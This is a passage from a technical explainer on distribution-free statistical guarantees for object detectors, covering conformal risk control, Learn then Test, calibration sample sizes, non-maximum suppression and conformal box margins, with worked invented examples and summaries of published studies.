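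The engineer can also use the formula to correct for this. Using the 41st lowest score instead of the 50th reduces the chance of a miss rate above 5% to about 8%. The average miss rate falls from 5% to 4.1%, but the lower threshold lets through some extra false alarms. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same distribution to compute the calibration set size needed for a chosen level of confidence.

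Fractional losses have no such universal formula, because the spread depends on how much the loss varies between images. In the polyp experiment with CRC, the average loss was so close to the limit that many of the 1,000 splits must have exceeded it. Some of the spread between splits came from measuring the loss on only 781 test images. Angelopoulos and Bates derive a formula for this effect on coverage. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test examples at α = 0.1, it gives a standard deviation of 0.0134 for the measured coverage, compared with 0.0095 for the true coverage.

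### Limiting the chance of an unlucky calibration

A high-probability guarantee limits how often calibration produces a detector that exceeds the limit:

$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability here is over the draw of the calibration set, and δ is the chance of failure that the engineer accepts, often 0.1 or 0.05. This resembles the tolerance regions that statisticians developed in the 1940s, which contain, for example, 90% of a population with 99% probability. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) compares the two kinds of guarantee.

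Neither an expected-loss guarantee nor a high-probability guarantee implies the other at the same limit α. A high-probability guarantee allows a fraction δ of calibrations to fail, and the risk in those could be far above α, so for losses between 0 and 1 it only ensures that the expected risk is below α + δ. Markov's inequality turns an expected-loss guarantee into a high-probability one, but CRC would have to run with a limit of 0.01 to keep the risk below 0.1 with 90% probability.

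*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a much better method for monotone losses. For each setting $\lambda$, the method computes an upper confidence bound $\hat R^+(\lambda)$ that is at least as large as the true risk $R(\lambda)$ with probability 1 − δ. It then picks the least cautious setting such that the bound is below α at that setting and at every more cautious one.

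The method needs no correction for checking hundreds of thresholds, because the risk never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. Suppose the risk changes continuously, and let λ\* be the least cautious setting whose true risk is α. The method can fail only by picking a setting less cautious than λ\*, which requires the bound at λ\* to be below α, the true risk there. This happens with probability at most δ, because λ\* is a single point that does not depend on the calibration data.

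How much caution this adds depends on the bound. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, for losses between 0 and 1:

$$\hat R^+(\lambda) = \hat R(\lambda) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 499 images and α = δ = 0.1, the square root is 0.048, so the mean miss fraction in the calibration set must be below 0.052. With CRC, the limit would be 0.098. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which combines two sharper inequalities, gives a limit of 0.074. For a yes-or-no loss, an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives a limit of 0.080, and Bates and colleagues recommend always using this calculation for such losses.

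For fractional losses they recommend the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound, which works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before seeing each image, bets that its loss will be below some value *r*. If the true risk is *r* or more, the gambler's money cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. So if it exceeds 1/δ, we can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that the risk is below *r*. The bound is the smallest *r* for which this happens. When the losses vary little from image to image, the gambler can bet more aggressively, which makes the bound tighter.

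All these bounds assume that the calibration images are drawn independently from the deployment distribution, which is a stronger assumption than the exchangeability that CRC needs.

### Testing many settings at once

The argument about λ\* fails if a more cautious setting can increase the loss, or if there are several parameters and their settings have no single order from less to more cautious. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) removed both restrictions by treating calibration as multiple hypothesis testing. The procedure has four steps.

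1. Choose a finite grid of settings before looking at the calibration data. A setting can combine several parameters.
2. For each setting, take as the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds α.
3. Compute a p-value for each null hypothesis from the calibration images.
4. Reject null hypotheses with a method that keeps the probability of even one false rejection below δ. The settings whose hypotheses it rejects are certified.

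A valid p-value is rarely small when the null hypothesis is true: the probability that it is at most *u* is itself at most *u*. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the setting meets the limit. For a loss between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value,

$$p = \min\Big\{ e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat R,\alpha),\,\alpha)},\;\; e\cdot P\big(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n\hat R\rceil\big)\Big\},$$

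where $h(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ and Bin(*n*, α) is the number of failures in *n* independent trials that each fail with probability α. The first term is a sharp form of Hoeffding's inequality. The second is Bentkus's inequality, by which fractional losses behave no worse than yes-or-no losses, up to a factor of *e* ≈ 2.72.

Step 4 is necessary because the small chances of error on each test add up. If 20 settings all exceeded the limit and their tests were independent, testing each at a level of 0.1 would wrongly certify at least one of them 88% of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies a setting only if its p-value is at most δ/*N*, where *N* is the number of settings. The chances of error then add up to at most δ, even though all the tests use the same images.

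Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the settings. The engineer orders the settings in advance, usually from most to least cautious, and tests each at the full level δ until one fails. The procedure can certify a setting that exceeds the limit only if it wrongly passes the first such setting in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. The order must not depend on the calibration data used for the tests. The guarantee holds even if the order is bad, but the procedure may then stop before it reaches any useful setting.

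This invented example has 499 calibration images and α = δ = 0.1. It reuses two thresholds from the CRC example and adds two lower ones.

| Confidence threshold | Mean miss fraction | Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.003 |
| 0.08 | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.21 |
| 0.15 | 0.097 | 0.98 |

Fixed-sequence testing starts at a threshold of 0.05, certifies 0.05 and 0.08, and stops at 0.1. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.1/4 = 0.025, so it certifies only 0.05. CRC selected 0.15 from the same data. For a monotone loss like this one, fixed-sequence testing gives the same threshold as the upper-bound method when both use the same inequality.

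With probability at least 1 − δ, all certified settings meet the limit simultaneously. The engineer can therefore choose any of them, and can even reuse the calibration images to find the one with the fewest false alarms. Ordinary tuning doesn't allow this, because the search favours settings that looked good by luck.

The same procedure handles several risks, each with its own limit. For each setting, the engineer computes one p-value per risk and keeps the largest. If the setting breaks any limit, the p-value for that risk is unlikely to be small, and the largest p-value is at least as large. Adding a risk doesn't require dividing δ further, but it can reduce the number of settings that pass.

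Sometimes no setting passes, for example because the detector proposes no suitable box for too many of the objects. The method then certifies nothing, so its guarantee remains valid without the fallback setting that CRC needs. Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation*, had the same problem with object outlines, because no single parameter value gave accurate outlines for enough objects. They return several outlines from different parameter values and guarantee that at least one is probably good. This suits a farmer picking out a field in a satellite photograph, who can choose among the outlines, better than an automatic brake, which needs a single answer.

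Later papers widen the choice of methods. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends expected-loss guarantees to non-monotone losses and several parameters. The size of its bounds depends on stability, meaning how little the risk of the chosen setting changes when one image is added to or removed from the calibration set. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) is for users who cannot set a risk limit in advance. Its bounds for monotone losses hold at all settings simultaneously, so a user can compare the trade-offs, pick a setting and then see which limit it meets. Such uniform bounds can be loose. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed one for *Learn then Test*, and it performed much worse than testing in their experiments.

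### The original detection experiment

*Learn then Test* introduced this approach to object detection in an experiment on instance segmentation, in which the detector marks the pixels of each object instead of only drawing a box. Angelopoulos and colleagues used a pretrained detector from detectron2, a software library by Facebook AI Research, on photographs from COCO. They tuned three parameters together: a confidence threshold, a threshold for including a pixel in an object's outline, and a threshold for including a class in the object's set of labels.

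Each parameter mainly affected one of three risks:

- The recall risk was the average fraction of objects that the detector either missed or assigned to the wrong class. Its limit was 0.5.
- The IoU risk was one minus the average IoU between the kept outlines and their objects, also with a limit of 0.5.
- The class-coverage risk was the average fraction of kept detections whose label set did not contain the true class, with a limit of 0.25.

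The grid had 50 × 5 × 25 = 6,250 settings. Angelopoulos and colleagues randomly split 5,000 images into 3,000 for calibration and 2,000 for evaluation, and repeated this 1,000 times. With δ = 0.1, the Bonferroni correction required each p-value to be at most 0.1/6,250, or 0.000016. Under the simple Hoeffding bound, the measured risk would have to be 0.043 below its limit, compared with 0.020 for a single setting, because this margin grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of settings.

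The procedure kept all three risks within their limits. Class coverage was close to its limit, while recall and IoU were well inside theirs. This reflects how Angelopoulos and colleagues chose among the certified settings. They looked first for small label sets, then for many detections and finally for a high IoU.

The limits are very loose for any safety use. A recall risk of 0.5 allows the detector to miss or misclassify half of the objects in an average image. The rule for pairing detections with objects has no minimum IoU, so a detection can count as finding an object that it barely overlaps. Angelopoulos and colleagues defend the limits as stringent because a false detection counts as a failure of class coverage. False detections also count against the IoU risk, but they do not directly affect recall, so this defense doesn't explain the recall limit. The experiment showed that one procedure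 can control three linked, non-monotone risks of a detector, but it did not test whether a detector can meet strict limits.

According to Andéol and colleagues, other researchers later used the method to control precision and recall together in medical images. The grid could also include suppression thresholds, because the method does not require the loss to be monotone in any parameter.

### How many images a certificate needs

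The most favourable case is a setting with no failures at all in the calibration images. If its true failure rate were α, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent images would be $(1-\alpha)^n$, and this is also the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value. To certify the setting, we need

$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this gives 299 images. For 0.01%, it gives 29,956. At 95% confidence the number is close to 3/α, so a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many images.

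Raising the confidence level requires far fewer additional images. At 99.9% confidence, certifying the 1% limit takes 688 images without a failure. Testing more settings also requires fairly few additional images. With a Bonferroni correction for 6,250 settings, 1,168 images without a failure would be enough to certify the 1% limit at 95% confidence.

Each failure raises the number of images required. Meeting the 1% limit takes 473 images with one failure, 628 with two and 773 with three. A detector that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of processing 299 images without a failure. An engineer should therefore collect enough images for a detector that is comfortably better than the limit to pass despite a few failures.

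For losses that are not zero, Bates and colleagues give a rough guide to calibration set size, based on simulations with one million repetitions per case. They call a set large enough when the upper bound is within 10% of the true risk. About 1,000 examples were enough for a risk of 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001. The usual normal approximation was less conservative, but it sometimes covered the true risk less often than it should, especially when the risk was small.

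These counts assume independent images. Thirty thousand frames from one afternoon's drive contain far less information than thirty thousand images from separate journeys. If the loss measures missed objects, images without objects should not count towards the total either.

### Which guarantee suits which user

The choice depends largely on how many separate calibrations contribute to the outcome that matters. Suppose each of 200 hospitals calibrates a nodule detector on its own scans. CRC controls the average miss fraction across the hospitals, so those below the limit offset those slightly above it. A health service that cares about the total number of missed nodules may find this acceptable, but a patient at a hospital above the limit may not.

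A carmaker that installs one calibrated detector in every vehicle cannot average over many calibrations. An unlucky calibration affects the whole fleet, and driving more kilometres does not correct it. A regulator who must approve that detector also needs a statement about its specific risk. A high-probability guarantee fits both cases better. Even then, δ describes the reliability of the calibration procedure, not the fraction of cars that will exceed the limit, since all the cars share the same detector.

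The carmaker must also account for every calibration attempt. If engineers calibrate ten detectors separately at δ = 0.05 and submit whichever passes, the chance that some unsafe detector passes could be as high as 50%. They can avoid this by including all ten detectors in one grid and correcting for the total number of settings.

With large calibration sets, the two guarantees lead to similar thresholds. With small ones, a high-probability guarantee may be impossible. For example, an engineer with 150 labelled fire images cannot certify a miss rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence, even if the detector catches every fire. CRC can still set a threshold, since it needs only 99 images for that limit, but the detector's true miss rate would exceed 1% in about 22% of calibrations.

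## Can non-maximum suppression be covered by a guarantee?

The methods described so far calibrate the confidence threshold but do not change NMS. NMS can remove the only good box around an object, as it did with the partly hidden pedestrian, and no confidence threshold can restore that box. CRC cannot directly calibrate the suppression threshold by raising it until NMS removes few enough good boxes, because a higher suppression threshold sometimes makes the detector lose an object it had found.

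### How gentler suppression can lose an object

Three candidate boxes, A, B and C, have the same size and vertical position in an image. Each is 100 pixels wide, and their left edges are at 0, 29 and 50. A has the highest score and C the lowest. The IoU is 0.55 for A and B, 0.65 for B and C, and 0.33 for A and C. The image shows two people, whose annotated boxes have left edges at 0 and 70. A fits the first person exactly. C matches the second with an IoU of 0.67, but B's IoU with the second is only 0.42, below the 0.5 needed for a match.

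| Suppression threshold | Boxes kept | Miss fraction | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A, C | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | A, B | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | A, B, C | 0 | 1 |

At an overlap threshold of 0.5, A removes B, and C remains because its overlap with A is small. At 0.6, B remains and removes C, so the second person has no box. At 0.7, all three boxes remain.

Non-maximum suppression keeps or removes a box depending on which of its higher-scoring neighbours were kept. Raising the overlap threshold can keep a box that then removes another, so the sets of boxes kept at different thresholds are not always nested, and the miss fraction can fall and then rise again. The proof of conformal risk control (CRC) requires that the loss never increase as the threshold rises, so it does not apply here.

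The earlier repair for non-monotone losses still works. It replaces the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. In the example, the losses become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the loss at 0.5 now counts a miss that occurs only at 0.6. CRC is valid with these losses, but in crowded images it may have to choose a very high suppression threshold, which leaves many duplicates.

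### Fixing NMS before calibration

Andéol and colleagues avoid the problem by treating NMS as part of the frozen detector. They set the suppression threshold to 0.5 in all their experiments and discard boxes that score below 0.001, a value they chose without looking at the data. The network and its fixed NMS then form a single function from images to boxes, so CRC can calibrate the confidence threshold as usual.

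The suppression threshold must not depend on the calibration images. Suppose an engineer runs CRC at five suppression thresholds on the same images and keeps the result with the fewest false alarms. The theorem applies to each run on its own, but not to the run selected this way. Choosing the threshold on separate labelled images keeps the guarantee valid.

This approach provides a guarantee for the output of the whole detector, including NMS, but it cannot recover objects that NMS removes, which raises the lowest achievable miss fraction. Later steps of SeqCRC also need at least one box per image to survive NMS, or at least one per object if the matching is one-to-one.

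Removing duplicates after calibration can break the guarantee. Lu and colleagues address this problem for sets of object outlines. Their method removes near-duplicates so that every discarded outline has an IoU above a chosen threshold with one that is kept. Because a discarded outline may have been the only good one, they compute a new IoU level at which the guarantee holds.

Geometry limits the damage. One minus the IoU behaves like a distance and obeys the triangle inequality. If a candidate overlaps an object with IoU τ, and duplicate removal replaces it with a box that overlaps it by at least η, the replacement overlaps the object by at least

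$$\tau + \eta - 1.$$

With η = 0.7, a candidate with an IoU of 0.8 ensures that a kept box has an IoU of at least 0.5. With η = 0.5, the bound is only 0.3, too low for the usual matching rule. The same bound applies to greedy NMS, because every box it removes overlaps a kept box by at least the suppression threshold. The bound does not prevent one kept box from representing two people who are close together.

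### Filtering before or after suppression

If the NMS settings are fixed, an engineer can run NMS once on all candidates and then try many confidence thresholds on the boxes it keeps. The final boxes are the same as if the candidates had been filtered by score first, because greedy NMS never lets a box affect a higher-scoring one. Boxes with equal scores need a fixed rule for which comes first.

The argument fails if a low-scoring box can change a high-scoring one. Box fusion allows this because it merges overlapping boxes instead of choosing between them. A common version averages their scores and takes a score-weighted average of their coordinates. Suppose two boxes have left edges at 0 and 20 and scores of 0.8 and 0.2. Fusion gives one box with a left edge at 4 and a score of 0.5. A confidence threshold of 0.6 removes this box if applied after fusion, but keeps the first box, with its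 score of 0.8, if applied before. Lowering the threshold can therefore lose an object when filtering comes first. Running fusion on all candidates and filtering afterwards makes the outputs nested again.

The order of thresholding and suppression also matters for soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of removing them. A widely used version multiplies the score by $e^{-\text{IoU}^2/\sigma}$, where σ controls the strength of the reduction. With σ = 0.2, a box with a score of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.55 with a better box drops to 0.18. A confidence threshold of 0.3 keeps this box if applied before soft-NMS and discards it if applied after.

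Greedy NMS itself loses the property if the filter uses something other than the score NMS sorts by. For example, if a filter for implausible box sizes runs after NMS, an oversized box can remove a good box that overlaps it and then be rejected by the filter, so both are lost.

### Testing both thresholds together

The multiple-testing method from *Learn then Test* does not need a monotone loss, so it can certify pairs of confidence and suppression thresholds that keep the miss fraction within its limit.

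This invented example has nine pairs, 499 calibration images and α = δ = 0.1. The p-values come from the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula.

| Confidence threshold | Suppression threshold | Mean miss fraction | p-value | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.052 | 6.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.058 | 0.0016 | 7.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.055 | 0.0008 | 9.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.15 | 3.8 |
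| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.063 | 0.0085 | 4.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.060 | 0.0029 | 6.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.077 | 0.15 | 4.0 |

The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.1/9, or 0.011. Four pairs pass, and the engineer can choose the one with the fewest false alarms, which has a confidence threshold of 0.10 and a suppression threshold of 0.6. At a confidence threshold of 0.15, the miss fraction rises slightly when the suppression threshold increases from 0.6 to 0.7, but the tests remain valid.

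If the engineer had fixed the suppression threshold at 0.5, even fixed-sequence testing would have certified only a confidence threshold of 0.05, with 6.0 false alarms per image. Fixing it at 0.6 would have produced the same pair as testing the grid. Joint testing is therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance which suppression threshold suits the images.

With 499 images, the highest mean miss fraction that can pass falls from 0.074 when one setting is tested to 0.064 for nine settings and 0.056 for a hundred. By Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the same margin as for a single setting requires about twice as many images for nine settings (ln(90)/ln(10) ≈ 1.95) and three times as many for a hundred.

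A good testing order helps more settings pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a method that arranges the settings as a graph and divides δ among some of them at the start. When a setting passes, its share of δ goes to its neighbours, which then have a better chance of passing. For NMS, testing could start at a low confidence threshold and a high suppression threshold, then continue to neighbouring settings. If the best order is unclear, an engineer can learn it from a separate part of the labelled data.

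Angelopoulos and colleagues used such graphs to tune two thresholds of an image classifier, one for rejecting unfamiliar images and one for determining the set of labels. They tested a grid of about a million pairs on 8,000 calibration images. With δ = 0.1, the chosen pair exceeded a risk limit in about 10% of random splits, which is as often as the guarantee allows, so a very fine grid need not make the method overcautious. However, the graph had a natural direction because their risks were monotone in each threshold separately, and NMS offers only a rough direction.

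No published study appears to have certified a suppression threshold in this way. The detection experiment in *Learn then Test* did not vary that threshold. The closest detector study, *Efficient Precision Control in Object Detection Models* (Blot, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues, 2025), counted follicles, the structures that contain egg cells, in microscope images of mouse ovaries. It combined the confidence threshold with a limit on how deep inside the ovary a box could lie, because follicles occur mostly near the edge. Another version replaced the depth limit with a threshold on the score of a separate network trained to recognise false detections.

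They required precision to average at least 0.4, with a failure probability of 0.001. Over 100 random splits with 35 calibration slices each, precision stayed above the target with high probability. However, recall dropped sharply when they used only the confidence threshold. The small calibration set explains much of this drop. By the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula, 35 slices can certify a precision of 0.4 at this level only if the measured precision is at least about 0.71. Adding the second threshold recovered part of the lost recall without retraining the detector.

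The 35 slices also contain less information than 35 independent images would. Six to eight slices came from each mouse, so the full set represents about five animals. Blot and colleagues kept all slices from each mouse in the same part of the data, which makes the test fairer but does not make the calibration slices independent.

### Verifying the pipeline around one image

Another approach keeps both thresholds fixed and checks whether small disturbances of a given image can make a detected object disappear. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, do this for complete YOLO detectors, including NMS. They start from a labelled photograph and a distribution of small random changes to it, such as sensor noise. They aim to show, with confidence 1 − β, that for at least a fraction 1 − α of the changed copies, some box that survives NMS has the right class and a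 sufficient IoU with the object.

An exact proof for every possible change is infeasible for such large networks. Liu and colleagues note that even basic methods for tracking the possible outputs could need over 5,000 GB of memory, so they estimate the range of the network's raw output from samples and apply exact reasoning only to NMS.

The method first runs the network on 30,000 changed copies of one image and uses the largest change in each output number to set a range for that number. It then runs the network on 5,000 new copies and finds the smallest factor that stretches all the ranges enough to contain the new outputs. This is essentially the rank argument, with copies of one image in place of different images. Each copy's score is the stretch factor it needs, and the method takes the largest of the 5,000 scores. Because the second step fits only one number, the required sample size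 does not grow with the number of network outputs, which is in the hundreds of thousands.

**Checking NMS.** The next step looks for a candidate box that meets two conditions for every output within the ranges:

- It has the right class, passes the confidence threshold and overlaps the object enough.
- No box of the same class that scores at least as high and overlaps it enough to suppress it fits the object poorly.

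If such a box exists, NMS always leaves a good box, because it either keeps the candidate or removes it in favour of another box that also fits the object. The check does not need to work out which boxes survive, so it avoids the chain of dependencies in the three-box example. Liu and colleagues express the conditions as an optimisation problem and give it to a standard solver.

The check can fail even when NMS works correctly. In the three-box example with a suppression threshold of 0.5, NMS keeps C and finds the second person. But C does not pass the check, because B scores higher, overlaps C by 0.65 and fits the second person poorly. The check doesn't account for A removing B first. At a suppression threshold of 0.7, C passes because no box overlaps it enough to suppress it.

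This caution makes the check easier to use with CRC. A box that passes at one suppression threshold also passes at any higher one, since fewer boxes can suppress it. Lowering the confidence threshold cannot make it fail either, because the added boxes score lower and cannot suppress it. For calibration images without random changes, the share of objects with no passing box is therefore a monotone loss in both thresholds. If one box may count for several objects, this loss is never smaller than the share of objects left without a good box after NMS. An engineer could fix a sequence of threshold pairs in advance, with falling confidence thresholds and rising suppression thresholds, and let CRC choose among them. This approach would be somewhat more cautious than necessary in crowded images.

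The estimated ranges form a high-dimensional rectangle, which may include outputs that the network never produces. If the NMS check finds an output that fails, the method uses further samples to estimate how far it is from the nearest output the network can produce. If that distance is very small, the method reports the detector as unsafe for this object. Otherwise, it refines the region by removing a ball around the failing output and repeats the check.

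With one round of refinement and α = β = 0.0099, the errors of the separate steps add up to about 2%, so at least 98% of changed copies keep the object, with 98% confidence. This takes 37,000 samples: 30,000 and 5,000 for the ranges, and 2,000 for the refinement, which also reuses earlier samples. Liu and colleagues calculate that an older sampling method would need more than 11 million samples for the same problem.

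This particular statement could be tested much more simply by running the entire detector on changed copies of the image and checking whether it still finds the object each time. By the formula for a test without failures, 194 successful copies are enough for 98% probability at 98% confidence, or 274 for five objects in one image with a Bonferroni correction. The larger computation, however, describes the raw output before NMS, so an engineer can use the same ranges to examine other suppression thresholds or other kinds of failure.

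Liu and colleagues tested eight YOLO networks on 100 randomly chosen COCO images containing more than 520 objects, with a confidence threshold of 0.25 and a suppression threshold of 0.45. The random changes were at most 1/255 or 2/255, which is one or two steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. They then compared the method's verdicts with the results of one million random changes. Between 98.6% and 100% of the detections verified as robust were indeed robust, depending on the network and the size of the changes.

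That percentage, which they call certified robust accuracy, counts only verified detections, so it is not the share of all objects that the detector finds. The method failed to verify 2.7% of robust detections in the best case and 14.8% in the worst. Its lower bounds on the IoU were loose, differing on average by about 0.4 to 0.5 from the worst IoU that a deliberate attack on the image could produce. The older sampling method, run with a million samples and a weaker guarantee, was looser still and took four to ten times as long.

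The guarantee covers one photograph and one chosen distribution of changes. It does not cover a new street, a different pedestrian or fog. It also does not rule out a rare change designed to fool the detector, since the detector may still lose the object in up to 2% of the changed copies. The method needs the object's annotated box, so engineers can use it on labelled images before deployment but not to check each new image on the road.

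To make a claim about new scenes, one would have to treat the image as the unit again and count how many images fail verification. Even if all 100 images had passed, this would only show with 95% confidence that at most 3% of similar images would fail.

### Replacing suppression with a calibrated score

The non-monotonicity arises because NMS either keeps a suspected duplicate or removes it entirely. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (Gilg, Teepe and colleagues, 2023) proposes adjusting the scores instead. A box that heavily overlaps a higher-scoring box is probably a duplicate, so its score should be low, and how low should depend on how often such boxes are duplicates in labelled images.

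IoU-aware calibration uses two numbers for each box: its original score and its highest IoU with any higher-scoring box of the same class. It uses labelled images to fit a smooth function that turns these numbers into the probability that the box is a true positive. The method needs no suppression threshold and can process all boxes in parallel.

Gilg and colleagues first tried it on a Faster R-CNN detector. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the 5,000 COCO validation images, with 60% used for fitting and 40% for testing. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a box's score and the share of true positives among boxes with similar scores. All rows except the last use ordinary score calibration, which ignores overlap.

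| Treatment of duplicates | mAP | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 0.11 |
| Greedy NMS | 40.8 | 0.22 |
| Soft-NMS | 41.3 | 0.23 |
| Box fusion | 37.5 | 0.47 |
| IoU-aware calibration | 41.4 | 0.03 |

The new method matched the best form of NMS, even though Gilg and colleagues tuned the NMS settings on all the validation images, including those used for testing. In seven further comparisons with different detectors, its mAP was mostly within a few tenths of a point of the best NMS result.

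The calibration errors are harder to compare. Leaving all duplicates in place gave a lower error than NMS, though the detector was nearly useless, because the output then contains many poor boxes with scores near zero, which are easy to calibrate. Some of the new method's advantage may have the same cause.

Calibrated scores are estimates fitted to a set of images and carry no finite-sample guarantee. Gilg and colleagues warn that the scores can become over- or under-confident when conditions change, or perform worse in much more crowded scenes. However, the method makes a guarantee easier to add. Once the function is fixed, a single threshold on the new score determines the output, so the sets of kept boxes are nested as the threshold varies. An engineer could fit the function on one set of labelled images and use CRC on another to set the threshold. The same approach works for Soft-NMS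 if its settings are fixed and filtering comes last.

In the three-box example, C would receive a lower score because it overlaps B, even though B is itself a poor box. But C would remain on the list, and a low enough threshold would recover the second person. A detector that needs a very low threshold to find people in crowds will probably also keep many duplicate boxes around people standing alone.

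### Detectors without NMS

Some detectors avoid the problem because their training removes the need for a separate suppression step. Most networks learn from several boxes per object, which encourages duplicate predictions. DETR and Sparse R-CNN instead assign each annotated object to exactly one predicted box during training and treat the others as background. The network learns to give one box a high score and its duplicates low scores.

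Gilg and colleagues measured how much NMS still helps detectors that work without it. Adding it raised mAP from 40.49 to 40.56 for DETR, from 45.49 to 45.67 for Sparse R-CNN, and from 40.66 to 40.73 for CenterNet. These gains are very small compared with the 27 points that NMS added to Faster R-CNN, so the three detectors left few harmful duplicates.

In 2023, Gilg and colleagues still described one-to-one training as slower and less accurate than comparable training for detectors that use NMS. It has since spread to fast detectors, including RT-DETR and YOLOv10, and Ultralytics offers it in some recent YOLO versions.

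A detector without NMS has no suppression threshold, so calibration doesn't have to account for that threshold's non-monotone effect. The confidence threshold alone determines which boxes remain, and lowering it can only add boxes, so conformal risk control (CRC) applies without any assumption about NMS. But the network must still distinguish a duplicate box from one around a second object nearby, and no threshold can recover an object if the network proposes no suitable box for it.

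False alarms remain as well. RT-DETR-L and YOLOv10n, whose false-alarm counts differed so widely in the apple study, both belong to this family.

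## Can box positions and class labels be guaranteed too?

A limit on missed objects still allows badly placed boxes. At the usual matching IoU of 0.5, a box of the right size can be shifted sideways by a third of its width and still match, leaving a third of the pedestrian outside. A path planner that treats the edge of the box as the edge of the pedestrian would steer too close. The class label can also be wrong. Conformal methods handle both problems by adding margins to the boxes and predicting sets of labels instead of single labels.

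### Margins around a box

Take one annotated object and the box that matches it. On each side, measure how far the object sticks out of the box, counting the distance as negative where the box extends beyond the object. The largest of the four distances is the smallest equal margin that makes the box contain the object:

$$s = \max\{\hat b_{\text{left}} - b_{\text{left}},\;\; \hat b_{\text{top}} - b_{\text{top}},\;\; b_{\text{right}} - \hat b_{\text{right}},\;\; b_{\text{bottom}} - \hat b_{\text{bottom}}\}.$$

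Here $b$ is the annotated box and $\hat b$ the predicted one, with coordinates counted from the top-left corner of the image. Suppose the predicted box runs from 100 to 140 horizontally and from 50 to 150 vertically, and the annotated box runs from 96 to 138 and from 52 to 157. The four distances are 4, −2, −2 and 7, so the score is 7 pixels.

With 99 matched objects and α = 0.1, the margin is the 90th smallest score. By the rank argument, the enlarged box for a new matched object contains it completely with probability at least 90%, provided the object is exchangeable with these 99. *Object Detection With Probabilistic Guarantees* (De Grancey, Adam and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to pedestrian detection, and later work on detectors builds on it.

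A fixed margin in pixels affects small boxes far more than large ones. Ten pixels on every side turn a 20 × 20 box into a 40 × 40 box, but a 200 × 200 box only into a 220 × 220 box. A multiplicative margin is instead a fixed share of the box's width and height. At 10% per side, the two boxes become 24 × 24 and 240 × 240. To calibrate this margin, the engineer divides the horizontal distances by the predicted width and the vertical ones by the predicted height before taking the maximum.

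The score is a maximum over the four sides, so one application of the rank argument covers all of them. An engineer can also calibrate a separate margin for each side, but then each margin has its own chance of failing. The Bonferroni correction calibrates each margin at α/4, so the four chances add up to at most α. For α = 0.1, this raises the minimum number of calibration objects from 9 to 39.

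Andéol and colleagues compared the options at α = 0.1, where "two margins" means one margin for the left and right sides and another for the top and bottom.

| Separate margins | Left | Top | Right | Bottom | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 96.3% |
| 2 | 19.6 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 16.2 | 97.4% |
| 4 | 26.3 | 24.9 | 28.1 | 14.3 | 98.0% |

The single margin already exceeded the 90% target, and splitting it only made the boxes larger. They point out that the result could differ where objects tend to stand in a row and most errors are horizontal.

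Correcting each side separately also makes sense when a detector errs consistently in one direction. *TriCCOT* (2026), a detector for use on board spacecraft, adjusts each side of its candidate boxes independently before a second network classifies their contents. The corrections can be negative, so a side that usually extends too far moves inwards. The Bonferroni correction makes the prediction regions larger than necessary when the errors on the four sides occur together. *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions* (Cyusa Mukama, 2024) reduces this excess by modelling the dependence between the errors with a copula, a function that describes how several quantities vary jointly.

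Some applications need both lower and upper bounds on an object's size. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) therefore gives each edge of the box an interval, and counts a success only if all four true edges lie inside their intervals. It can pool all classes or calibrate each one separately. Separate calibration adapts the interval widths to each class but needs enough labelled objects of every class.

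The size of the margin depends on how predictable a detector's errors are, which average precision does not measure. Andéol and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical detectors. One always draws centred boxes that are slightly too small, and the other draws larger boxes shifted at random. The second can have the higher average precision, but both need about the same margin, so the second's boxes are bigger once the margin is added.

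### Coverage of the objects the detector found

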